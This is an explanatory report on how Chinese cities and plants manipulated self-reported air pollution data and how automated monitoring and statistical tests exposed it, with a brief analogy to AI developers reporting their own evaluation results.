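# Automated emissions monitoring and the manipulation of pollution data in China, and what it suggests for AI test reporting

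## How pollution is measured and reported in China

China's central government judges city officials partly by their cities' air quality, and environmental regulators judge coal plants by their chimney emissions. For years the cities and plants supplied these figures themselves, and economists who studied the cities' figures found signs that many were false. Between 2012 and 2014, the government connected the city monitors to a network that sends readings to Beijing in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) found that reported particle pollution then rose by about 35 percent, while satellite measurements showed no matching change in the air. The episode bears on a question that also arises outside pollution, which is whether figures supplied by the party being judged become trustworthy when an automatic instrument sends them straight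 to the judge.

This report concerns two separate systems for monitoring air pollution. Ambient stations measure pollution in a city's air, whatever its source, and their readings are used to judge the city's officials. Continuous emissions monitoring systems (CEMS) are instruments in a plant's chimney that record the concentration of pollutants in the escaping gas, usually every hour, and their readings are used to judge the plant. The central government eventually took control of the ambient stations from the cities, but it has left the chimney instruments with the plants.

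### The path of a reading

To measure PM10, the airborne particles 10 micrometres or less across, an ambient station pumps air through a sampling head that keeps out larger particles. An analyser measures the mass of the remaining particles in micrograms per cubic metre of air. A computer in the station logs the result and sends it out over a network. Someone then checks the data, and the government publishes them. Control over these steps has changed twice at the city stations.

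| Step | City station before automation | City station, 2012–14 to 2016 | City station since 2016 | Plant chimney (CEMS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air intake and analyser | City bureau | City bureau | Company under contract to the central government | Plant or its contractor |
| Station computer | City bureau | City bureau | Same company, running central software | Plant or its contractor |
| Checking the data | City bureau | City staff, with central cross-checks | Same company, then the national monitoring centre | Local regulators |
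| Delivery to government | City bureau submits its figures | Automatic, in real time | Automatic, in real time | Automatic, to an online government platform |

The word "automation" is slightly misleading because many cities already had automatic analysers in the 2000s. Greenstone and colleagues note that the equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same when a city joined the new network. The network changed how readings were reported and checked. Previously, a city's environmental bureau collected the readings and submitted figures that the central authority did not validate. Under the new system, the central government received the readings in real time, and a station triggered an alert if its readings differed from those of nearby stations. The government also tightened the rule on missing data, raising the minimum for a valid daily PM10 average from 12 hours of readings to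 20, and for a valid annual average from 60 days to 324.

City bureaus kept running the stations for some years after that. They no longer controlled the reporting, but they still controlled the air intake because they held the keys and maintained the analysers. In 2016 the environment ministry moved the work to six companies it had chosen by tender (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*).

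The instructions for handing the stations over to companies show how many points of access a station has. The China National Environmental Monitoring Centre, the ministry body that runs the national network, set them out in slides dated August 2016, *国控城市站社会化运维交接及后续工作解读*. Local staff had to surrender every key and instrument password and remove all remote-control software from the station computer. Inspectors had to confirm that nobody had changed the analysers' important settings, and the centre's own program had to fetch the data. Until early November 2016, local monitoring staff reviewed the readings online. After that, the company reviewed each day's readings by noon the next day, and the centre rechecked them before passing them back to the province and the city. The local authorities' remaining role was to provide the building, the electricity and the network connection.

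By 2023 the network had 1,734 stations in 339 cities. The logging software at each station sends its readings to national, provincial and city authorities at the same time, according to a tender document from the same centre, *国家环境空气质量监测网监测数据传输技术服务项目需求书* (2023). Each city can therefore see its own figures, but the national authorities receive them directly rather than through the city.

*Air pollution emissions from Chinese power plants* (Tang, Xue and colleagues, 2020) divides a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) into a sampling system that draws and filters the flue gas, an analyser, and a data processing system that collects and reports the results. The instruments sit downstream of the plant's pollution controls, so they record what escapes from the chimney. Dialogue Earth's *People power* explains that the plant installs and maintains the equipment, or pays a contractor to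 do it, and connects it to the government's platform. The readings go directly to the government, but they come from equipment that belongs to the plant being judged.

Local regulators are supposed to make up for this with random inspections at least once a quarter, and a firm that deletes or forges data risks heavy fines and criminal punishment. Regulators also have to decide which automatic readings count. Pollutant concentrations can look abnormally high just after a plant switches off its equipment, because less air is moving through the duct. Dialogue Earth reports that the raw data showed 12,596 apparent violations over eight months, of which University of Chicago researchers confirmed only 5,366. The ministry wrote in 2016 that evidence from on-site checks took precedence over the automatic data. Even if a reading reaches the regulator unaltered, an official must still judge it valid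 before it counts, and that official may work for a local government that depends on the plant for growth.

### The index and the blue-sky day

During the 2000s the public saw the Air Pollution Index (API) rather than PM10 readings. The API was a daily score from 0 to 500, with higher numbers meaning dirtier air. Ghanem and Zhang (2013) describe the calculation in *Effortless Perfection*. For each of three pollutants (PM10, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide), the city averaged each station's readings over the 24 hours to noon, so that the score could appear that afternoon. It then averaged across stations and converted the result into an index. The highest of the three indices became the city's API.

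The conversion used straight lines between fixed points. For PM10, a concentration of 50 micrograms per cubic metre gave an index of 50, a concentration of 150 gave 100, and a concentration of 350 gave 200. Between two neighbouring points the formula was:

index = I₁ + (C − C₁) × (I₂ − I₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

Here C is the measured concentration, C₁ and C₂ are the fixed concentrations on either side of it, and I₁ and I₂ are their index values. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a day when PM10 averages 220 and the index is 100 + (220 − 150) × 100 / 200 = 135.

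A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if its API was 100 or less. PM10 was the main pollutant on nearly three quarters of the days in Chen and colleagues' sample of 37 large cities, so for most cities a blue-sky day meant a PM10 average of 150 or less. Beijing officially had 285 blue-sky days in 2009, but a resident who photographed the sky every day that year counted only 180 on which it was blue.

The old rule on missing data, which required at least 12 hours of readings a day, made the blue-sky threshold easier to reach. Suppose PM10 at a city's only station is 120 for half the day and 200 for the other half. The true average is 160, which gives an API of 105, so the day doesn't count as a blue-sky day. If the bureau discards six of the dirty hours and blames a faulty instrument, the remaining 18 hours still satisfy the rule. Their average is about 147, which gives an API of 98, and the day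 now counts even though nobody entered a false reading. Ghanem and Zhang consider this averaging stage the most likely place for manipulation, whether through outright falsification or loopholes like this one.

Counting days also discards most of what the instruments measure. Beijing's blue-sky days rose from 274 in 2008 to 285 in 2009, which the city presented as steady improvement, but the average API of blue-sky days across Chen and colleagues' sample worsened over the same period, from about 66 to 71.

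### Why officials had a reason to alter the figures

Blue-sky days helped cities earn the title of "national environmental protection model city", which the central government had awarded since 1997. From 2003 a candidate needed blue skies on at least 80 percent of the days in a year, or about 292 days, and in 2007 the government raised the threshold to 85 percent, or about 310 days. Candidates also had to meet many other conditions, including ones on income per head, economic growth and waste treatment. Chen and colleagues knew of no city that the ministry had stripped of the title.

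An annual ranking of 113 key cities applied steadier pressure. Air quality was worth 20 points, more than any other indicator. Between 2006 and 2010, a city with automatic monitors got all 20 if more than 85 percent of its days were blue-sky days, and none if fewer than 30 percent were. In between, Ghanem and Zhang report, the score was 20 × (p − 30%) / 55%, where p is the share of blue-sky days. Within that range, one more blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. Cutting a day's API from 300 to 110 added nothing, although it would have done far more for people's lungs than cutting it from 101 to 100, which made the day a blue-sky day.

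Officials cared about such scores because their superiors used them in deciding promotions, but those superiors also rewarded economic growth. A mayor who wanted more blue-sky days could close factories or make them burn cleaner fuel, which would hurt the local economy somewhat. Some cities did this for short periods when they were about to miss a target. Ghanem and Zhang do not count that as manipulation, because the air does get cleaner, however briefly. The mayor could also have the figures altered, which had almost no downside as long as nobody could check. Chen and colleagues call it virtually impossible for the ministry to verify every city's figure every day. The bureau that produced the figure was formally a branch of the ministry but also part of the city government.

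Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, here the central government, delegates a task to an agent, here the city's officials, whose interests differ from its own and whose actions it cannot fully observe. Tougher targets do not solve the problem because they give officials more reason both to clean the air and to fake the result, and which they choose depends on the expense and risk of each. Much of the theory looks for contracts that would align the two sides' interests. Greenstone and colleagues treat automatic monitoring as an alternative that may work better, in which the government keeps the same rewards but makes it harder for officials to hide what they do.

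### How the two systems developed

The table gives the main dates. Its date for the chimney monitor requirement, 2007, comes from *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018). Dialogue Earth traces a first rule for coal plants to 1997, but the early data were unreliable because the equipment had no common technical specifications.

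| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | The ministry begins publishing a daily API, for 86 cities | Chen and colleagues |
| 2007 | The ministry requires certain plants, mainly high emitters, to run CEMS | Karplus and colleagues |
| 2008 | The US embassy in Beijing begins posting its own hourly pollution readings | Greenstone and colleagues |
| 2012 | The government revises its air standards, and the stricter Air Quality Index replaces the API | Greenstone and colleagues |
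| By January 2013 | First wave of station automation: 74 cities | Greenstone and colleagues |
| End of 2013 | 14,410 firms must start putting hourly chimney data online | Karplus and colleagues |
| By January 2014 | Second wave: another 116 cities | Greenstone and colleagues |
| By November 2014 | Third wave: new stations in the remaining 177 cities | Greenstone and colleagues |
| 2016 | Companies under central contract take over the stations | Fisman and colleagues |

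The embassy's monitor was small but influential. It measured PM2.5, the finer particles 2.5 micrometres or less across, which China did not yet regulate, so nobody could compare its readings directly with official PM10 figures. But they were more detailed than the official statistics and typically looked worse, and Chinese officials could not alter them. Public doubt about the government's figures grew, and Greenstone and colleagues present the new standards and the automatic network as partly an attempt to regain trust.

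Barwick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *From Fog to Smog* that after the 2013 programme began publishing pollution data in real time, residents avoided polluted outdoor air more and spent more on protective products, which reduced deaths from pollution. Using conservative assumptions, they estimated the health benefits at roughly ten times the programme's cost or more.

The government is still expanding automated monitoring. A State Council regulation in force since January 2026 calls for more automated and "smart" monitoring, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on ecological environment monitoring* (2025). CGTN (2026) reports plans to upgrade more than 3,000 air and water stations and to cut manual involvement in key national monitoring work by 70 percent by 2030.

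### Evaluations of AI models

AI developers also report on themselves. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It might consist of several hundred programming problems, or of requests for dangerous help that the model should refuse, and a rule for scoring the answers. Outside testers examine some models, but the developer usually runs most of the evaluations of its own model on its own computers and chooses which results to publish. Customers and regulators are in roughly the same position as the ministry in the 2000s, because they receive scores from the developer whose model is being tested and rarely see the underlying data.

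## Reported values that cluster just below a limit

Most Chinese cities in the 2000s had no independent record of PM10 to check the official one against. Economists therefore looked for signs of manipulation in the official figures themselves, and the obvious place to start was the blue-sky threshold. A bureau that measured an API of 103 could gain a blue-sky day by reporting 99, and residents were unlikely to notice a four-point difference. If bureaus did this often, the record would contain too many days just under the limit and too few just over it. This excess of reported values just on the favourable side of a limit is called threshold clustering.

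### What the test measures

Honest figures can cluster too, so researchers look for something narrower, which is a sudden jump in frequency exactly at the limit. The usual discontinuity test comes from the economist Justin McCrary, who published it in 2008. The researcher sorts the reported values into narrow bins and counts the days in each. The next step is to fit one smooth line to the counts below the limit and another to the counts above it, giving nearby bins more weight, and to extend both lines to the limit. Without a jump, the two lines should meet there. The test measures the gap between them in logarithms:

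θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

Here f₋ and f₊ are the heights of the lower and upper lines at the limit. A θ of zero means no jump. A θ of −0.69 means that values just above the limit are half as common as values just below it. The t-statistic is θ divided by its standard error. If there were no jump, the t-statistic would fall below −1.645 by chance only 5 percent of the time.

Ghanem and Zhang's test distinguishes a pile-up of days below the limit from a sudden jump in frequency at the limit. They treat a city's pollution on any day as the sum of a part the city controls and a part it doesn't, such as the weather. A city that closes factories to meet its target can move the controlled part below the limit, and many days will then pile up there. But the uncontrolled part still spreads the results across the limit, so the frequencies should fall gradually.

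Suppose a city aims for a PM10 average of 130 on its bad days, and the weather shifts the result up or down with a standard deviation of 30. Out of 100 such days, about 12 will land between 140 and 150, just low enough to count as blue-sky days, and about 9 will land between 150 and 160. The results cluster below the limit, but the number of days doesn't drop suddenly at 150. To produce a sudden drop honestly, the city would have to be able to hit 149 while reliably avoiding 151.

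Nobody can control a city's air precisely enough to keep landing just below a limit. Chen and colleagues cite measurements at Peking University in which conditions such as wind, rain and humidity accounted for 40 percent of the variation in PM10. The daily figure is also an average over many hours and usually several stations, which smooths it. An official watching the running average could order a factory to close at the last moment, but the effect on the air takes time to appear and is hard to predict.

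### Chengdu in 2007

In *Seeing Through the Smog*, the American environmental consultant Steven Andrews compared how many days each city reported an API of 96 to 100 with how many days it reported 101 to 105. He expected the two counts to be roughly equal. In 2007, Chengdu reported 52 days in the lower band and none in the upper one.

If each of those 52 days had an even chance of falling on either side, the probability that all of them would fall on the lower side is 1 in 2⁵², or about 1 in 4.5 quadrillion. Assuming an even chance slightly favours Andrews's case, because days become rarer as pollution rises through this range. But even if three quarters of borderline days naturally fell in the lower band, the probability would be about 1 in 3 million. Andrews was also searching for extreme cases, and Chengdu in 2007 heads his list of the 30 most lopsided results. He had at most about 600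 combinations of city and year to choose from, so even with the three-quarters assumption, the chance of finding at least one result like this would be only about 1 in 5,000. Polluted weather tends to last for several days, which makes neighbouring days alike, but it hardly determines whether a borderline average comes out at 148 or 152.

Real cuts in pollution don't explain the pattern any better. Chengdu also reported 46 days with an API above 105. If the city had been closing factories to rescue borderline days, the closures must have either brought the API within the limit or left it more than five points over, every time.

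Andrews calculates that if half of the 52 days had actually exceeded the limit, the city would have had 26 fewer blue-sky days and its worst year since at least 2001. Kunming, one of the cleanest large cities, reported 22 days just under the limit in 2006 and none just over. Reclassifying half of those days would have dropped it from ninth to 24th among 108 ranked cities, so even a city with little pollution had a reason to report values under the limit.

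The same cities had reported far more balanced figures a few years earlier. Xi'an had 21 days in the lower band and 20 in the upper one in 2000, but 48 and 0 in 2007. Chongqing went from 24 and 28 in 2001 to 56 and 1 in 2003. These shifts are hard to explain by a permanent feature of the local air or instruments.

Andrews also had figures for individual stations in Beijing. In 2007, those stations together produced 191 daily readings equal to an API of exactly 100 and none equal to 101. The clustering in the city's overall figure disappeared when he recalculated it from the stations Beijing had used in earlier years, which suggests that the choice of stations played a part. According to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*, Beijing's government had denied his earlier allegations about the capital's figures but did little to prove him wrong.

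### The jump across 37 cities

Andrews compared counts without a formal test, but Chen and colleagues ran one on 126,688 daily reports from their 37 cities between June 2000 and October 2009. The cities reported an API of 99 on 1,367 days, 100 on 1,005 days and 101 on 509 days.

Chen and colleagues first had to rule out the API formula itself as the cause. The formula changes slope at some of its fixed points, which can create a jump in the number of days even when nobody has manipulated the data. This happens at an API of 50. Below that point, one unit of PM10 adds one point to the index, and above it two units are needed, so each index value covers twice as wide a range of pollution. The number of days rises from 1,408 at 50 to 2,034 at 51. At 100, the slope for PM10 stays the same. The slopes for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide do change there, but in a direction that would make days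 just above 100 more common, which is the opposite of what the cities reported.

As a further check, they converted the API back into concentrations for days when PM10 was the main pollutant and tested for a jump at 150. The table restates their estimates as percentage drops in frequency from just below the limit to just above it.

| Reports | Drop at an API of 100 | Drop at a PM10 of 150 |
|---|---|---|
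| All | 54% | 47% |
| 2000–2002 | 34% | 40% |
| 2003–2006 | 62% | 50% |
| 2007–2009 | 59% | 48% |
| Model cities, from the year before the award | 79% | 57% |
| All other reports | 41% | 42% |

The jump grew after 2003, when the blue-sky target for model cities took effect, as one would expect if officials were responding to the target. But it grew much less in the PM10 figures than in the API, and a sizeable jump already existed before 2003. The model city rule seems to have strengthened a practice that other incentives had started.

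In the year they won the title, model cities also reported more values just below the limit if they were short of blue-sky days late in the year. Chen and colleagues measured the pressure on a city at the end of September by dividing the blue-sky days it still needed by the days left in the year. In the winning year, a city that needed blue skies on 60 percent of the remaining days was 6.2 percentage points more likely to report a PM10 between 140 and 150 on a given day in the last quarter than one that needed them on 10 percent, and 3 points less likely to report one between 151 and 160. These effects are large, because only about 6 percent of all reports fell in the lower range and 2 percent in the upper one. After a city had won, pressure no longer had a significant effect.

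This result fits manipulation well, but it rests on few cities. Only nine of the 37 won the title during the period, and six of those won in 2003 or later, when the numerical target applied. The jump at 100 was also as large after the award as before it. Perhaps cities kept up the practice because the annual ranking still rewarded blue-sky days.

Another comparison is harder to explain without manipulation. Among the nine winners, the share of days with an API of 96 to 100 rose from 5.9 percent in earlier years to 7.2 percent around the time of the award, while the share at 101 to 105 fell from 2.5 to 1.8 percent. Both ranges are dirtier than average, so cleaner air should have made both rarer.

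### What visibility and satellites showed

If cities had really kept their air pollution just below the limit, other measures of the air should show a break there too. Chen and colleagues bought daily visibility records from the China Meteorological Administration, which had no blue-sky target to meet. They also used aerosol optical depth, a satellite measure of how much the particles in a column of air block sunlight.

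The satellite data had no obvious jump at any value, including on days when the reported API was near 100. The visibility records jumped at round numbers such as 10 and 15 kilometres, because human observers estimate distances and tend to round them. These jumps were no more pronounced on days with an API near 100 than on other days.

The same comparison also produced evidence in the cities' favour. When the API was higher, visibility was lower and satellites detected more particles, as expected if the API reflected real pollution. Chen and colleagues had expected this relationship to weaken near 100, where they suspected false reports, but it did not. They conclude that the count of blue-sky days was open to manipulation but that the API still contained useful information about pollution. Both findings can be true, because lowering a reading from 103 to 99 adds a blue-sky day but barely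 changes the correlation. The comparison is rough, however, because satellites cannot measure particles through cloud, and Chen and colleagues had usable satellite data for only half the days.

After allowing for weather and national trends, they also found no significant improvement in the API, visibility or satellite readings just before a city won the title.

### Which cities, and on which days

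Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily concentrations of all three pollutants for 2001 to 2010 from the national monitoring centre. This better data let them test each city separately without converting the API back to concentrations.

They list 61 cities with suspect PM10 reports, or 55 percent of the 111 for which they give a verdict. Nine of the 61 are borderline cases that miss the 5 percent significance level at the test's main setting, so the "about 50%" in their published abstract is the safer summary. The list includes Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing but not Shanghai. Shenyang has the most statistically significant jump, so the evidence is strongest there, but other cities may have altered data on more days.

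Ghanem and Zhang tested so many cities that chance alone would have produced five or six false alarms. The true number may be a little higher, because eleven cities have a significant jump in the wrong direction, with more days just above the limit than just below it. No official would want that, so something other than manipulation must occasionally create jumps, presumably in both directions. Even so, false alarms could account for only a minority of the suspect cities. When they repeated the test at arbitrary limits of 100 and 200 micrograms, where officials had nothing to gain, the jumps disappeared apart from a few unreliable cases.

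The discontinuity test pools ten years of reports, so it cannot show under what conditions a city misreports. For that, Ghanem and Zhang developed a method they call panel matching, which compares neighbouring cities in similar weather:

1. They paired cities in the same province that were each other's nearest neighbours. After they dropped one pair that lay too far apart, 13 pairs remained.
2. They kept the days on which PM10 was the main pollutant and sorted them into groups with similar visibility, wind speed, temperature and rainfall.
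3. Within each group, they compared the whole range of API values that the two cities reported. The days did not have to be the same dates, as long as the weather was alike.
4. They tested whether the two sets of values could have come from the same distribution, and made the test stricter to allow for the large number of comparisons.

The reasoning is that two neighbours with the same weather and visibility should have about equally polluted air, so a large difference between their reports suggests that one of them is altering its figures.

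Nine of the 13 pairs showed such a difference, and each of the nine included at least one city that the discontinuity test had also marked as suspect or borderline. In eight of the nine, the differences appeared mostly on days with good visibility and little wind, which Ghanem and Zhang describe as the days when manipulation is hardest to detect. Residents can see that a smoggy day is not a blue-sky day, but on a fairly clear day they cannot tell whether the API is 95 or 105. Light wind also disperses less pollution, so a city is less likely to have a blue-sky day without manipulating its data.

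The method makes the strong assumption that visibility and weather reflect pollution in the same way in both cities. This might not hold for neighbours with different industries. Fine particles reduce visibility more than coarse dust does, so a dusty city could honestly report more PM10 than its neighbour on an equally clear day. Ghanem and Zhang generally found no difference in the pattern for pairs on the coast, where sea winds might matter. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but the finding about clear, still days rests on 13 pairs and deserves less confidence than the jump itself.

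### How many days the cities altered

A significant jump does not show how many reports were false. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that number for 111 cities. An earlier version, *Turning a Blind Eye?* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2018), explains the method.

They assume that officials altered only days that had narrowly missed the limit and that they always moved them below it. All the false figures, and all the true ones they replaced, should then lie within a window around the limit, which they set at 135 to 180 micrograms. Reports outside the window count as honest. For each city and year, they fit a flexible curve to the reports outside the window, using only the total number of days inside it, and read off how many days should truly have been at or below 150. The difference between the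 reported and the expected number is the estimate of manipulation:

share of blue-sky days altered = (F − G) / F

F is the reported share of days at or below the limit, and G is the share the curve implies. If a city reported 285 blue-sky days and the curve implied 265, the method would count 20 days, or 7 percent of those reported, as manipulated.

The estimates for Beijing range from 4 to 16.8 percent of reported blue-sky days, depending on the year, and total about 208 days between 2001 and 2010. That is about 21 days a year, which would have been worth roughly two of the 20 points for air quality in the annual city ranking. The other cities with a full ten years of data averaged about 94 altered days over the decade, and the highest estimate among them was 396.

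Ghanem and colleagues also tested whether any of 48 characteristics of local leaders predicted manipulation. Their procedure selected only one, whether the city's Communist Party secretary had attended an elite university. Cities with such a secretary altered the data for about 2.4 more days a year, against an average of 8.5. No characteristic of the mayor predicted manipulation, although the mayor ran the city's daily administration. The researchers suggest that graduates of elite universities had better prospects of promotion and so more to gain from good figures. This is a correlation, and these secretaries differed from others in many ways, including how often they had worked in the central government.

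The estimates can be too low because they leave out any false report about a day whose true average was above 180. They can also be too high, since they lack the safeguard that makes the discontinuity test convincing. If a city closed factories on a borderline day and really brought its air from 160 down to 145, that day could add to the excess over the curve and be counted as manipulated. The figure of 208 days for Beijing is best read as the size of the anomaly near the limit, most of which is probably manipulation.

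### What a jump cannot reveal

A discontinuity test detects only manipulation that treats the two sides of the limit differently. If a bureau subtracted 50 micrograms from every reading, it would gain many blue-sky days, but the whole distribution would shift and no jump would appear at the limit. Ghanem and Zhang acknowledge this and think it unlikely to matter much, because a city that reports every day cannot know in advance what its figures for the whole period will look like, and so cannot easily disguise its changes. That is a good reason to think careful forgery is unlikely, but a city could subtract a fixed amount or move a station to a cleaner district without knowing its future figures.

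The test also needs a lot of data. Chen and colleagues cite simulations of a similar test, which compares each bin with its two neighbours. In those simulations, the test worked well with more than 500 observations but needed more than 5,000 to detect a small jump. One city produces 365 daily reports a year, and only a fraction of those lie near the limit. Chengdu's figures for 2007 are suspicious without any formal test, but a city that altered five daily reports a year could escape notice for a long time.

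The test also cannot identify who altered the figures or how. The published figures would look much the same whether an official typed in a false number, discarded the dirtiest hours or left a dirty station out of the average. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive and write that convicting a manipulator would take an independent, direct measure of pollution. Satellite readings, which researchers later compared with coal plants' own reports, are one such measure. Stoerk (2015) concluded in *Statistical corruption in Beijing’s air quality data has likely ended in 2012* that the problem near the limit had probably stopped in Beijing by the time the automatic network arrived.

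Clustering near the limit is also too small to have distorted average pollution by much. If a typical city altered 8.5 days a year and moved each of them across the entire window, from 180 down to 135 micrograms, its annual average would fall by about 1 microgram, or about 1 percent of the average across Ghanem and Zhang's cities. Reported PM10 rose by about 35 percent when the stations were automated, and Greenstone and colleagues found that cities with dirtier air had understated it more. The 1 percent and 35 percent figures cover different years, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap between them suggests that most of the understatement left no jump at the limit.

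## What changed when city stations reported automatically

Automating the city stations made it possible to check the whole record for manipulation, not just the days near a limit, because the same instruments kept measuring PM10 while the way their readings were reported changed. If officials had been reporting honestly, the figures should have stayed about the same.

At some stations, reported pollution changed sharply as soon as monitoring was automated. One station in the development zone of Shijiazhuang, a city in the northern province of Hebei, had been reporting roughly 100 micrograms of PM10 per cubic meter. Immediately after automation, its readings ranged from 200 to 800. A station in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, had reported about 11 micrograms with hardly any variation, which would be remarkably clean air for a large city. After automation, its readings rose several-fold. Two other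 stations, in Beijing and the southern port of Beihai, barely changed. Greenstone and colleagues picked these four as illustrations, but the yearly averages across the stations in their study also change abruptly at automation.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported PM10 (micrograms) | 87 | 85 | 112 | 106 | 94 | 88 |
| Aerosol optical depth (satellite) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

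Taken at face value, the official figures suggest that the air was no cleaner in 2016 than in 2011, but the satellite measure fell by 23 percent over the same years.

### What the government automated

The government expected the new network to cost more than 2 billion yuan. Most of the money went on instruments for PM2.5, ozone and carbon monoxide, which the official figures had not covered before. The stations kept their old PM10 analysers, which is very important for the study because new ones could have caused a jump in the readings by themselves.

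The new system closed the old loophole of leaving out a day's dirtiest hours. The central government received each reading before a city bureau could drop or change it, and a day with six hours missing fell short of the new 20-hour minimum. The bureau also could not discard whole days very often, because a valid monthly average now needed 27 days of data instead of five. Lowering the readings at the station itself could set off the alert for disagreement with nearby stations.

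The hourly readings also appeared on ministry, provincial and city websites and on many phone apps, so anyone who had saved the original number could notice if it was later changed.

These measures addressed the usual methods of cheating. Greenstone and colleagues learned from regulators that officials typically selected which readings to report or misreported them. The press favoured more colourful methods, such as spraying water in front of a monitor, but the researchers suspect that these were less common in routine reporting.

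### How the study measures the jump

Greenstone and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which estimates an effect from the jump in an outcome at a known date or cut-off. They looked for a jump in reported PM10 on the day each city automated its stations, a date they took from news reports. They had figures from before and after the switch for 654 stations in 123 cities. Of these cities, 60 were in the group due to automate by January 2013 and 63 were in the group due a year later. The new stations of the last group had no earlier readings to compare.

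Their equation, in slightly simplified notation, is:

P = β₁D + β₂f(d) + β₃D·f(d) + β₄W + α + m + u

P is the PM10 level that one station reported on one day. d is the number of days since the station was automated, and is negative for earlier days. D is 0 before automation and 1 from that day on. f(d) describes the trend in the readings, and D·f(d) lets that trend change after automation. W stands for temperature, rain, humidity and wind. α is the station's usual level, m is the usual level in that calendar month, and u is whatever remains unexplained.

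The coefficient β₁ is the size of the jump in readings at the switch. To estimate it, the researchers first subtracted from each reading the part that the station, the month and the weather would predict. They then fitted one straight line to the remaining values before the switch and another to those after it. They gave more weight to readings closer to the switch and none to readings more than 263 days away. If the earlier line reached 65 micrograms on the day of the switch and the later line started at 100, β₁ would be 35.

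The method is useful because gradual changes have little effect on it. Cleaner fuel or a growing economy would change the slope of the lines but would not create a gap between them. A false result would require something else that affects the readings to change abruptly on or very near the same date.

The estimated jump is 34.9 micrograms, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 46. Without adjusting for station, month or weather, the estimate is 34.7, and other ways of fitting the curves to the daily data give between 27 and 36. Greenstone and colleagues cite earlier research in China implying that a permanent increase of 35 micrograms would shorten the average life by about 2.2 years.

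The widely quoted figure of 35 percent is the jump divided by the average after automation, which was 99.5 micrograms. As a share of the 85 micrograms that the stations reported on average in 2012, the jump is about 41 percent.

### Whether the air itself got worse

Independent satellite data show no jump in aerosol optical depth when the stations switched, which is evidence against the most obvious alternative explanation, that pollution really rose. The estimated change is −0.005, against an average of about 0.56, and the margin of error allows for a real rise of at most about 6 percent. Readings from American consulates in five Chinese cities showed no significant jump either.

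The satellite evidence is not entirely consistent. Two of the less flexible specifications in the working paper show a rise of 4 to 6 percent in optical depth, which disappears when the fitted curves are allowed to bend more. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reran the study's code and reproduced its results. They also rebuilt the weather data in several ways, and the PM10 jump remained. With these data, they found some evidence of a jump in the satellite readings in one part of the sample, but it was too small to matter economically and did not appear in the full sample.

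A bigger limitation is that optical depth only loosely tracks changes at any single station, because it covers the whole column of air above the ground. It might not show a modest worsening at ground level, though it would be much more likely to show a real increase of a third across 123 cities.

Sudden changes in the weather could also raise pollution. The researchers ran the same test on temperature, rain, humidity and wind speed and found no clear jump in any of them. The air may have been slightly damper and calmer after the switch, with humidity about 2 percentage points higher and wind speed about 0.15 metres per second lower in a few estimates. The main estimate already adjusts for both.

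### Chosen dates and bad winters

Cities could automate before their deadline, and half of the January 2013 group and 14 percent of the January 2014 group did. A bureau that had been underreporting pollution might have switched in a season when pollution was falling, so that the natural decline masked the correction. Greenstone and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for the 84 cities that switched on the deadline itself, which they had not chosen. Reported pollution in those cities jumped by 57 micrograms. Early switchers may have timed the change strategically or may have had less to hide, but their choice of dates did not create the overall result.

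The deadline cities, however, all switched on 1 January, in the middle of the most polluted season, and the equation adjusts for a normal January but not for an unusually smoggy one. A second analysis handles this better by comparing cities that automated on 1 January 2013 with cities that did so exactly a year later, so that smog affecting both groups in the same month cancels out. The table gives the rise relative to the last two months before the switch, first with only a seasonal adjustment and then against the nearest stations that had not yet switched. The percentages come from a logarithmic version of the second comparison.

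| Time since automation | Rise with seasonal adjustment only | Rise relative to nearest stations not yet automated | Second comparison as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 months | 60 micrograms | 46 micrograms | 27% |
| 3–4 months | 45 micrograms | 33 micrograms | 38% |
| 5–6 months | 28 micrograms | 29 micrograms | 34% |
| 7–12 months | 40 micrograms | 16 micrograms | 27% |

The rise in the first two months shrinks from 60 micrograms to 46 when compared with the nearest other stations, and to 31 when compared with all the later cities. So up to half of the rise in early 2013 also occurred in places that had not yet automated. The air may have been worse that winter, or some of the later cities may have started reporting more honestly before their own deadline. Either way, 57 micrograms is probably too high an estimate of automation's effect in the deadline cities, and the overall figure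 of 35 is safer to quote.

The published version of the paper calls the increase "immediate and lasting". "Immediate" is well supported, but the evidence for "lasting" depends on the unit. As a percentage, the increase holds fairly steady for a year. In micrograms, it shrinks to 16 in the second half of the year, an estimate too imprecise to exclude zero. One would expect a steady percentage if officials had been reporting a fraction of the true value, because the missing amount would then be largest in winter. The comparison cannot run longer because the other cities automated in January 2014.

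### Whether stricter data rules were enough

The higher minimum for valid data might itself have raised the averages. If bureaus had been leaving out their dirtiest days, having to include those days would raise the averages even if every number they had reported before was genuine.

To test this, the researchers looked at stations that had few gaps in the year before the switch and would have come close to meeting the new rule anyway. Where less than 10 percent of the PM10 readings were missing, the jump was 56 micrograms. With looser cut-offs of 15 to 30 percent, it was between 27 and 37 micrograms. If gaps in the data were the main cause of the jump, it should have been small at the stations with the fewest gaps, but it was not.

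This check can't detect hours missing within a day. The pre-automation figures are daily averages, and under the old rule a bureau could calculate one from as few as 12 hours of readings. A day would therefore count as present even if the bureau had discarded its most polluted hours. The study makes it unlikely that missing days explain the jump, but it can't distinguish invented numbers from averages of selectively chosen hours.

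### How officials had lowered the figures

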